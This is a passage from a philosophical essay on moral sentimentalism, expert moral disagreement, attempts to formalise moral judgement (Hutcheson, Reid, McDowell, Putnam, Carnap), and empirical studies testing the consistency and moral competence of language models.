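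Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a plan that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none of them. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. Participants then faced a similar problem with the opposite wording and split more evenly, perhaps because some were trying to be consistent with their first answer. But they were, if anything, more divided after seeing both wordings than after seeing only one.

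Some verdicts were more stable. Pushing the hiker scored 5.5 or 5.2, depending on the order of the dilemmas, so most people thought it bad either way. But the philosophers also disagreed about a principle that many of them had studied. About 60% said that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect, and this figure hardly changed with the order.

Philosophers are not reliably impartial either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found philosophers' moral verdicts changed depending on whether they or someone else performed the act. Other people's verdicts changed about as much, but in the opposite direction.

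Temperament may influence people's judgements even when they know the subject well. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that extraversion, a partly inherited trait, predicted experts' judgements on those topics. Extraverts and introverts are both normal. Hume noticed that gentle and bold people admire different virtues, and this result suggests that knowledge does not always remove such differences. However, the study concerned free will and responsibility, not which characters the experts admired.

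### Two explanations of the disagreement that remains

These results may arise because people share general values but rank them differently. This explanation fits Kurschilgen's experiment and the impressions of Curry and colleagues. It would be wrong if some society saw nothing good in, for example, helping relatives, or if people's rankings converged as they became better informed and more impartial. Researchers also need to check that the societies are judging the same situation. Curry and colleagues suggest that people value kin and group more highly where they seldom deal with strangers. If that is why two societies rank loyalty differently, each might endorse the other's ranking for the other's circumstances, and they would not really disagree.

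Another explanation is that the remaining disagreement comes from bias or from facts that people do not share. The ventilator experiment and the research in Madagascar both support it. Thomas Pölzler is investigating it in a project on the veil of ignorance, which runs from October 2025 to September 2028, according to the University of Graz's *Making Morality Impartial*. The project's summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, suggests that people on one or both sides of disputes such as abortion do not give enough weight to everyone's interests.

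If moral disagreement stayed the same or grew as people became better informed and more impartial, that would count against explaining it by ignorance or bias. Kurschilgen found that it grew, but only in a single experiment about fairness. A defender of the explanation can always suggest that the participants had missed some fact or had some hidden bias, much as Putnam could always recommend more discussion. To make the claim testable, the defender has to say in advance which facts matter, how to check that people know them, what counts as a stake in the case, and how much disagreement should remain once people are informed and impartial.

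Both explanations are probably right about some disputes. Self-interest explained the gap between young and old over the ventilator, but not the split within each age group. No study has yet combined full information, impartiality and a test of normal constitution, so the split might still disappear under those conditions, though the studies that come closest give little reason to expect this.

Even partial agreement supports the cautious claim of Hume's *Enquiry* that everyone has some preference for helping people over harming them, and Hume had allowed for a few dissenters. If calling an act wrong means that suitable spectators would disapprove of it, then many acts would still be wrong. The partner who ruined his benefactor probably acted wrongly in this sense, since Curry and colleagues found approval of returning favours and injuries in 43 societies and disapproval in none.

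Hume could no longer expect the common point of view to settle every case. If suitable spectators were divided about the minister, Hume's definition would not settle how to judge him. A rationalist could reply that half the spectators are wrong, but he would have to find the right answer by some means other than consulting their feelings. Hume had no such means, so the common point of view would not help people in the disputes where they most needed it. Clara and Pierre would have to bargain, vote or put up with the disagreement, and neither could claim that every sensible person was on their side.

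## Whether moral judgement can be reduced to formulas or rules

Even if Clara and Pierre agreed about the minister, someone who wanted a machine to judge him would still need a procedure for reaching the verdict. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a procedure exists, partly because they have looked for different things. To formalise moral judgement could be to find:

- a formula with inputs that somebody can measure,
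- a finite set of rules that decides every case, or
- any computable procedure at all, meaning anything a computer could carry out with enough time and memory. This includes a trained neural network, even if nobody can state the rules it follows.

A computer can work through any formula or any finite list of exact rules. So if no computable procedure could reproduce moral judgement, no formula or list of such rules could either. The reverse doesn't follow. Even if virtue has no unit of measurement, a machine might judge it as well as people do, since they manage without one.

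### Hutcheson's calculation of benevolence

The title page of the 1725 *Inquiry* promised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Hutcheson wanted to work out how benevolent people are from how much good they do. A rich man can easily do more good than a poor one, so he divided the good by the person's ability. With M for the quantity of public good, B for benevolence and A for ability:

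B = M / A

A person's own interest, I, complicates this. If someone helps others partly for his own gain, the good he does makes him look more benevolent than he is. If helping costs him something, his benevolence had to be strong enough to overcome the cost. Hutcheson therefore used two corrected formulas:

- B = (M − I) / A, when interest favours the action
- B = (M + I) / A, when interest opposes it

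These formulas were already in the first edition. The second edition added a derivation, which treats self-love (S) as a force that either helps benevolence or works against it. If self-love helps, M = (B + S) × A. If it works against benevolence, M = (B − S) × A. In both cases, I = S × A.

Suppose a storm floods the port. Clara, who could do 20 units of good, pays for shelters that do 12. She would have paid for only 10 units' worth if the shelters had not also protected her warehouse. A porter, who could do at most 4 units, does 2 by carrying people to safety and loses wages worth 1.

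| | Clara | The porter |
|---|---|---|
| Public good (M) | 12 | 2 |
| Ability (A) | 20 | 4 |
| Interest (I) | 2, in favour | 1, against |
| M / A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Corrected for interest | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Clara did six times as much good as the porter, but the porter is more benevolent when the good each did is divided by their ability. Hutcheson thought it joyful that poverty excludes nobody from "the most heroick Virtue". He also thought that dividing by ability nearly proved that we have a moral sense. If we approved only of benefits to ourselves, we would look at the benefit and ignore the ability. We don't like a barren farm any better when we hear that it yields as much as it can, but we do think better of a man who did little when we hear that it was all he could do.

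The formulas have odd consequences. Hutcheson said that the quotient can never exceed one, which a person reaches by doing all the good in his power. But if the porter had done all 4 units at the same cost, he would have scored (4 + 1) / 4, or 1.25. Hutcheson used the same arithmetic for evil, with hatred in place of benevolence. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modernised text of Hutcheson, objects that this makes a murderer less evil if he also stood to inherit his victim's money. Hutcheson equated the degree of moral evil with the hatred or neglect behind it, so it would not help to reply that the formula measures the murderer's hatred and not how bad the murder was.

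In the preface to the fourth edition, Hutcheson explained that he had left out the algebra because it "appear'd useless" and some readers disliked it. He kept the principles but stated them in words. If two people have equal abilities, the one who does more good is more benevolent, and if they do equal good, the one with less ability is more benevolent. These principles don't require units, but they don't tell us how to rank Clara and the porter, because Clara did more good and also had more ability.

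### Reid's demand for a measure

Thomas Reid's *An Essay on Quantity*, read to the Royal Society in 1748, responds to a treatise that applied ratios to virtue and merit. Reid did not name the treatise, but Hutcheson's *Inquiry* fits the description. Reid argued that mathematics applies only to what we can measure, and that many things have degrees but no measure. One pain can be worse than another, but nobody can say whether it is worse by a half or by a fifth. If we could, Reid thought, patients would tell their doctors the quantity of their pain as readily as they say when it began.

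Reid allowed that something without units of its own can be treated mathematically if each degree of it corresponds to a definite amount of something that has units. We cannot measure speed by itself, for example, but we can measure it by the distance a body covers in a given time.

Hutcheson could say that M / A measures benevolence just as distance divided by time measures speed. This is acceptable as a definition, and Reid held that no definition can be false. But we can measure distance and time with rulers and clocks, and we have nothing comparable for public good or ability. If someone estimated that Clara could have done only 12 units of good, her score would rise to 10 / 12, or about 0.83, and she would overtake the porter. We could not determine with any instrument whether 12 or 20 was right. Reid granted that such calculations can illustrate what we already know, but he did not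 think that anyone had ever learned anything from them.

Some kinds of public good can be measured, such as lives saved or years of life. If Hutcheson had defined M as the number of lives saved, Reid could not have objected to the counting. But somebody would have had to decide whether to count lives or years, and the formula can't settle that. Reid's objection also applies only to calculations. The rule "Keep your promises" requires no measurement, so a set of rules might succeed where a formula fails.

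### McDowell and Dancy on rules

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could capture a virtuous person's outlook. Graff (2024), who uses the argument against what engineers call artificial moral agents, quotes McDowell's claim that however subtle the rules were, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The argument is:

1. If a finite set of rules captured what virtue requires, anyone who applied them mechanically would always reach the verdict that a virtuous person reaches.
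2. For any such set, there are cases in which they would not.
3. So no finite set of rules captures what virtue requires.

The argument depends on the second premise, which Graff supports with the example of a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. If the man refuses, the robot might follow the rule "If refusing the medicine raises the risk of a lethal disease, alert the family". But whether it should alert them depends on how clearly the man is thinking and whether his family is overbearing. The designers could add that the family must be appropriately concerned, but they would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things. Graff also cites Martha Nussbaum, who argued that what we owe a friend depends partly on a shared history that nobody else could have.

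The uniqueness of friendships does not establish the premise by itself. Every river crossing is unique too, and engineers still apply the same mechanics to every bridge. A defender of rules can also say that "Treat your friends as irreplaceable" is a rule. McDowell would answer that nobody can apply this rule mechanically. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people can interpret any rule in more than one way, and that a further rule for interpreting it would have the same problem. According to Wittgenstein, people apply a rule in the same way because they share reactions and customs, which he called a form of life. But this applies to "add two" as much as to "be kind", and machines can add reliably. The regress of interpretations therefore does not show that machines cannot make moral judgements.

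Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and argues that moral reasoning does not need any principles, a view called particularism. He holds that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from a library. A defender of principles will say that the real principle was to return things to their owners. A particularist will then look for an exception, such as an owner who wants his gun back so that he can shoot his neighbour.

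Neither side can prove whether the exceptions to a moral rule ever end. But particularists have to explain how children learn right from wrong from a limited number of examples and then agree with their parents about many new cases. Unless the agreement is a coincidence, the children must have picked up some pattern. Particularists can answer that the children have learned a pattern nobody can put into words, just as they recognise their grandmother without knowing any rule about the shape of her face.

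### Learning from examples

An artificial neural network learns in roughly this way. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a computer adjusts these strengths until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Graff notes that Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that such networks might help explain moral learning. Marcello Guarini later trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it classified new cases with some accuracy.

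Taken literally, neither argument applies to a network of this kind. McDowell was considering codes that somebody draws up, and the network's code was not produced that way. Dancy denied that moral thinking needs principles, and no connection in the network need correspond to one. Yet the network is a computable procedure whose connection strengths and arithmetic amount to a finite list of instructions. McDowell's followers could claim that these instructions must also go wrong somewhere, but they would need a new argument. The old one was that any list of relevant features leaves something out, and nobody has given the network such a list.

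Graff accepts that networks may avoid the problem about rules, but argues that they still lack moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Suppose that the robot's patient must avoid gluten, and that the robot learns from examples to stop him buying bread. People would understand that the point is to protect him from gluten. The robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, in which case it will also stop him buying gluten-free bread when that comes on the market. Image classifiers make stranger mistakes, such as correctly labelling an image "panda" but then labelling it "gibbon" after changes too small for a person to notice.

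People also learn from a limited number of examples, but Graff thinks they have two advantages over networks. They share a biology and an upbringing, so they tend to find the same things similar. And their teachers explain what was wrong with an action, perhaps by asking, "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" Graff says that a network in training gets only a label, such as "wrong" or "wrong to this degree". He concludes that even an excellent record would not justify trusting the network in new situations. With a person, we would also consider the reasons she gives and whether she seems to understand them.

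He concedes that a network might in principle act as well as a good person, and denies only that we could reliably know this in advance. Part of his doubt applies to every learner. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a simple way to learn a general claim, which is to assume it is true and drop it if a counterexample turns up. A learner who does this changes his mind at most once and ends up right, but if the claim is true, he never finishes checking every case. The method also assumes that the words in the claim keep the same meaning as examples accumulate, and Wittgenstein's argument calls that into question for people as well as machines.

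The rest of Graff's case has dated quickly. He assumed that when a network goes wrong, its developers can only retrain it with more examples, since they can't explain the mistake to it or ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. People now do both with language models, which have learned from a vast amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and reproach one another. The models also give reasons. If Graff replied that reasons are a sign of understanding only in a creature that shares our form of life, and said this about every machine, whatever it does, then no behaviour could count as evidence of a machine's competence. Defenders of sentimentalism make the same mistake if they call a psychopath's verdict borrowed whenever he feels nothing. It would be better to test how well a machine's verdicts and reasons hold up in cases unlike those it has learned from.

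Graff allows machines to make moral decisions in some limited areas, where designers can list nearly everything that matters and we don't want officials to use discretion. His example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees. He contrasts this with the Dutch tax office, which falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms. Most of the parents had made innocent administrative errors. Better rules would have helped some of them, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes an innocent error from fraud.

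### Carnap's search for an algorithm

Science seems easier to formalise than ethics, so a failure to formalise it would be instructive. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap treated the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between two sentences. If he could define this relation exactly, anyone could calculate how strongly the evidence supported a hypothesis without relying on a scientist's sense of plausibility.

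One of the simplest rules of this kind, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, applies when each observation has two possible results, 1 and 0. If k of the first n results were 1, the probability that the next will be 1 is (k + 1) / (n + 2). After nine 1s in ten observations, for example, the probability is 10 / 12.

In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, Putnam reported a common complaint that Carnap had defined degree of confirmation only for extremely simple languages. Scientists need to consider much more complicated hypotheses. Putnam was then trying to extend Carnap's work, but by 1963 he had concluded that its larger aim was impossible. As Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam thought that a successful inductive logic would be the design for the cleverest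 possible learning machine. He required it to be computable and, if the data follow any computable pattern, to eventually start predicting correctly and continue to do so.

No machine can do both. To see why, take any computable machine and use it to write a sequence of digits. Before each digit, calculate the probability the machine gives to 1. If this is more than a half, the machine predicts 1, so write 0. Otherwise count it as predicting 0, and write 1. With Laplace's rule as the machine, the sequence begins like this:

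| Digit | 1s so far | Probability of 1 | Prediction | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixth | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 |

The digits alternate forever, a pattern a child would spot, but the machine is wrong every time because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. We could easily build a machine that detects alternation, but the same procedure applied to that machine would produce a different sequence that defeats it. The new sequence would also be computable, since we would produce it by running a computable machine and reversing its answers. So for every computable machine, there is a pattern it never learns that some other machine could predict perfectly.

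Carnap replied that he was interested only in laws of finite span, in which each result depends on a fixed number of the results just before it. He said no physicist would take seriously a law about what happens at prime-numbered positions, which was one of Putnam's examples. This reply partly succeeds, because a computable machine could learn every exact law of finite span. But a machine that learns only such laws is not the cleverest possible one, and Laplace's rule fails even by Carnap's standard, because it cannot learn alternation, which is a law of finite span.

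Putnam believed that scientists do better than any of Carnap's machines because they adopt the first hypothesis that fits the data, keep it until it fails, and then try the next. They will therefore reach the truth if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg argues, following earlier critics, that this comparison is unfair. The scientists' method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no computable procedure could supply all the computable ones. Given the same supply, Carnap's machine would do equally well. Putnam therefore found a limit on every computable method but did not show that human scientists are free of it.

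Later work has confirmed this limit. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the predictions of all computable predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well. The combination learns every computable pattern but is not computable. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) connects this with the basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel study languages rich enough to express arithmetic, which scientific theories need. Several natural ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of such a language give values that no formula of arithmetic can define. The most natural weaker system gives values that a formula can define but no computer can calculate.

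### Putnam on artificial intelligence

In the 1980s Putnam used a related construction to argue that a competence cannot certify a formal description of itself. In outline, suppose that a program accepts exactly those statements that a perfectly reasonable person would be justified in accepting, and that she is justified in believing this about it. Consider the sentence "The program never accepts this sentence". She reasons as follows:

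1. If the program accepted the sentence, it would be accepting a falsehood.
2. The program accepts only what I am justified in accepting, and I trust myself not to accept falsehoods of this sort.
3. So the program never accepts the sentence.

That is what the sentence means, so she is now justified in accepting it. But then the program accepts it too, so the sentence is false. Putnam concluded that she could not have been justified in believing that the program describes her competence. One could instead conclude that she should not trust herself so completely. Either way, a program that describes her competence perfectly might still exist.

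Putnam, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much* (1988), turned from logical limits to practical ones. He doubted that artificial intelligence had taught us anything important about the mind. We have rules for deductive logic, he observed, but nobody had found any for learning from experience. He borrowed an example from Nelson Goodman in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. From that pattern alone, we would predict that Ukuk, who speaks Inuit, will lose the language if he walks in. We reject the prediction because we know that people don't forget a language by entering a building, and a machine would need a vast amount of such knowledge.

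Putnam saw two ways to provide it. Programmers could write it all down, but he thought this would take generations and was probably impossible. Or they could build a machine that learns it from people, as a child does. He thought only the second project deserved to be called artificial intelligence, and he knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how to carry it out. Developers have since done something close to the second by training large networks on human writing, and the networks handle the Ukuk example easily. Putnam said in a note that he was not offering a proof that success was impossible. His practical doubts look less convincing now, but he also asked how much of intelligence "presupposes the rest of human nature". We see that knives are alike because we know what people use them for, and he suspected that we have an inborn ability to imagine ourselves in other people's situations.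 Hume and Smith gave much the same ability a central place in moral judgement.

In his Gifford Lecture *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, Putnam considered a simple argument that a computer could imitate anyone. People live for a finite time, and we need to describe their circumstances and behaviour only to a limited degree of accuracy. A finite set of computable functions must therefore match what a person would say and do in any circumstances within a fixed range. Putnam thought that this argument proves too much, because it applies to every physical system that lasts for a finite time. He also thought that it doesn't show that a computer could match human competence, meaning what people could do if they lived for ever and had unlimited memory, because it depends on life being finite and memory being limited.

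This also affects McDowell's argument. If we describe situations only to a limited degree of accuracy, a long enough list could contain a virtuous woman's verdict on every situation she might ever meet. If such a list counts as a set of rules, a finite set of rules can match her moral performance. McDowell would surely not count it, since nobody could write the list without already knowing her verdict on each case. His claim has to be about general rules that someone could apply without relying on her judgement.

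### From induction to ethics

Part of the limit on learning machines applies directly to moral judgement. Anyone who judges the minister by the effects of his harbours has to predict those effects, and no computable method of prediction works for every possible pattern. Putnam also held that judgements of plausibility in science are value judgements. If nobody can formalise those, nobody is likely to formalise judgements about cruelty either.

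But moral competence does not require anyone to detect every computable pattern. A wise and kind person may be hopeless at number sequences. Also, each digit of the sequence in the proof is whatever the machine did not predict, while whether the partner wronged the merchant does not depend in this way on a machine's output. In an invented case closer to the proof, a blackmailer might study a machine judge's program and hurt somebody whenever it recommends mercy. But he could do the same to a human judge whose decisions he had learned to predict.

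It is also unclear whether people are exempt from the proof. If human judgement is computable, the proof applies to us, and there are patterns that we will never learn. If it is not, we may be able to do something that no machine can, but the proof gives us no reason to think so. Putnam's example of the scientific method doesn't show that we can, since it relies on an unexplained supply of hypotheses. The argument about self-certification doesn't show it either, because a person who cannot certify a program that describes her own reasoning is in the same position as a machine that cannot certify its own. The argument also may not apply to moral competence, which may not include reasoning about programs. Logicians, for example, can certify a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses because they can use knowledge beyond how to play the game.

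Putnam's argument about entanglement implies that if nobody can say in neutral terms which acts are cruel, no formula for cruelty can have only value-free inputs. Hutcheson's formula has this problem, because somebody has to judge what counts as public good before calculating M. So does a rule that makes a machine punish betrayal, because whoever reports a betrayal to the machine has already made part of the moral judgement.

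This rules out one kind of input, but not computation. A computer can process the word "cruel" as easily as the word "copper". A network can learn from thousands of cases that people have called cruel, and may then apply the word to new cases much as they would. If cruel acts are shapeless, nobody will find a neutral definition by looking inside the network, but nobody can do that with a person either. Its designers would still have to choose whose use of the word it learns, and people like Clara and Pierre might give them different examples.

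## Tests of moral competence in language models

Language models are large networks that developers train mainly to predict the next word of human writing. That writing includes the views of people like Clara and people like Pierre. When someone tells a capable model the story of the merchant and his partner, its reply will condemn the partner and explain why. How we should interpret that reply depends on what a moral judgement is.

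If a moral judgement is a feeling, the model passes only if it feels disapproval, and good answers can't establish that because a model could learn to give them without feeling anything. If the judgement is a belief about how a suitable spectator would feel, the model only has to predict other people's feelings, as a deaf musicologist might predict which chords an audience will find harsh. If the rationalists are right, the model has to grasp the reasons against what the partner did. It should then reconsider if told that the merchant had robbed the partner for years, but not if told that the merchant's shop was painted green.

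Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, drew a similar distinction for engineers. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our minds can hope to build a "moral microscope", a machine that detects facts people have missed. Someone who denies such facts can hope only to simulate how people make moral judgements, as a forecaster simulates the weather. The microscope's results would be hard to check. If it indicated that Pierre was right about the minister, Clara could only compare that result with her other moral beliefs, and it is unclear why she should trust the machine over them.

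Both sides can accept a simulation, but they have to know what to simulate. Frank and Klincewicz thought the easiest machine to build would form moral beliefs but have no feelings and no motive to act on those beliefs, and there would be no moral facts for the beliefs to match. They admitted that a theory of morality is not true just because it is easy to implement.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard that still does not require feelings. According to Lu, a machine has an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles for itself, aim to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu contrasts AlphaGo, whose new strategies for the board game Go were studied by professional players, with the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on rules people gave it. Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, because they produce verdicts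 by predicting the next word, but also says that we should judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. By that standard, the fact that a model predicts words does not settle whether it can reason morally, and we would have to test whether it can derive and revise principles.

### Whether a moral benchmark needs moral facts

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build one for ethics. Their main argument is roughly:

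1. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with.
2. There are correct answers in ethics only if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
3. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, so researchers may not simply assume it.
4. So researchers may not claim that a benchmark measures how ethical a model is.

The Moral Machine experiment is one example. A self-driving car that matched the experiment's data perfectly would make the choices the volunteers favoured, but concluding that those choices were right would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is".

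The second premise is too strong. Hume defines a vicious act as one that displeases a suitable spectator, so a moral question can have a correct answer that depends entirely on feelings. A benchmark based on this definition would need verdicts from people who know the facts and have no stake in the case, and would have to leave out questions that divide them. It would therefore assume that such people agree on the remaining questions, but it would not assume moral realism. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly reply that existing benchmarks do not meet this standard, since researchers often take the answers from whoever happened to respond online.

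LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because rare situations keep arising that no set of questions covers. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, but a score can still be informative, just as we learn something about a driver from a test that doesn't cover every road. If developers followed their advice to talk about "values" and say whose, they would at least have to admit that a machine trained on Clara's verdicts has Clara's values.

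### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. According to the account of their paper in UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a model shows moral performance by giving appropriate answers, but moral competence requires giving them for the right reasons. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised the answer book can get full marks without understanding the subject. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people rely on it, for instance to allocate organs for transplant.

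They describe several obstacles to testing for it:

- Models have already met the standard test questions, along with what experts wrote about them. Researchers therefore need new questions, written so that a model which guesses the expected answer will go wrong. One of their examples is an odd case of artificial insemination within a family.
- Small changes in a question can change the answer. In one study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Researchers should ask every question in several forms.
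- Many considerations bear on a moral question, and others only seem to. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers should vary details of both kinds and see which ones change the verdict.
- Moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. No clever question removes this difficulty, so they suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

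Varying the details of a case is the most useful of these proposals, because it tests whether a verdict depends on the right reasons without asking the model to report them. But the researchers must decide which details are relevant, and people sometimes disagree about this. For example, they disagree about whether a patient's age should affect who gets the last ventilator.

Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, does not believe that current systems have moral competence. The paper's argument supports the more cautious conclusion that if nobody has adequate tests, we do not know whether the models have it.

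Asking a model for its reasons is a limited test of moral competence. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, but agreed less with those they believed a machine had written. So a model can produce convincing reasons, and readers' opinions of those reasons partly reflect what they think of machines.

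*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Nearly all of them tested the models' verdicts, and far fewer tested anything else.

| What the papers tested | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Weighing the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Adopting a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
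| Recognising when more information is needed | 3 |

In 52 of the papers, researchers scored verdicts against a reference answer, and in only ten did they ask whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues want more tests of the second kind, because reasonable people often disagree. They also object that almost every test gives the model a tidy story with the irrelevant details already removed. In only one paper did the model have to find the moral considerations in a stream of raw information.

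Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure these neglected abilities. They gave 12 published moral stories to six models and 22 members of the public. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer for each story, and another 590 people then compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the selected human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its score for identifying relevant features implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

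In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. This suggests that the models' earlier results depended partly on the stories having little irrelevant detail.

All six models are now old. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who took part in this research, thinks the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and appear to have the perceptiveness that earlier systems lacked. He takes competence to mean recognising, understanding and acting on reasons, rather than matching a set of right answers.

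### An artificial ideal observer

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" modelled on Roderick Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and would collect far more information than a person can. But unlike Firth's observer, it would start from the user's principles. If Clara cares most about national income and Pierre about the welfare of everyone affected, the advisor could tell Clara that the minister did well and Pierre that the minister did badly.

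This avoids Brandt's objection to Firth that ideal observers with different upbringings might react differently, since nobody expects the adviser to give all its users the same advice. It also means that the adviser cannot settle a dispute between two people whose principles differ. The adviser could still show Pierre that his verdict on the minister does not fit his own principles.

Recent experiments help show how closely language models meet Firth's three requirements. On consistency, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well, though the drop varied in size between models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to the labels in a question changed models'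 apparent preferences in Moral Machine dilemmas. People are inconsistent too, like the philosophers whose verdicts changed with the order of the questions. But a reader who consults an adviser because people are unreliable will want the adviser to be more consistent than people are.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models are dispassionate by adding emotions to 4,678 everyday situations that people disagree about. For example, the narrator feels relief in one version of "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" and sadness in another. Seven models rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, shifted most, by 1.21 points up and 1.15 down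 on average. Those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less.

Saim and Jiang also tested models on 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups that contained both reasonable and unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. In up to 20% of cases, adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. Again, the ratings of smaller models shifted more than those of larger ones.

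The emotions in this experiment belong to the narrator, whereas psychologists who used hypnosis or foul smells tried to change the feelings of the person judging. The shifts in the models' ratings therefore do not show that a model feels anything. Not all of the shifts are mistakes, because some sentences began "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which states a motive, and Hutcheson and Smith both thought motives matter a great deal. Remorse raised the ratings even though it is a negative emotion, perhaps because people think better of someone who is sorry. But human raters showed no such systematic shifts, so these words seem to affect the models, especially the small ones, more than they affect people.

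Being disinterested is harder to test. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save his hostages. They changed the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with "your family". Each change made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for benefits. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to benefits.

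A model whose answers shift towards saving your own family may still be impartial. Hume thought that people rightly praise a man for how he treats those close to him, and an impartial spectator may well approve of a father who breaks a rule for his child. The model would fail to be impartial if it excused you for doing this but condemned a stranger who did the same for his family. Researchers could test this by telling the same story about "you" and about somebody else. A model that gave the same verdict on both would be favouring families in general, which is a moral view, rather than favouring its user.

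### What the answers respond to

A competent judge must also distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote four descriptions of each of 17 actions ranging from very good to very bad, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. They asked people and models to rate the sentences for morality and for grammar. In another set of sentences, they included an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's cheap or expensive watch, and asked models what the object was worth.

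| | Correlation of morality with grammar | Correlation of morality with price |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings and actual prices | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open-weight) | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B (open-weight) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | no significant effect | 0.46 |

Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, mixed up morality and grammar. The closed models did not, but several of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, mixed up morality and price.

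The confusion came mainly from morality affecting the models' other ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and were unaffected by grammatical errors, but its grammar ratings depended partly on morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the pattern of internal activity that represented morality, the models rated grammar and prices more accurately.

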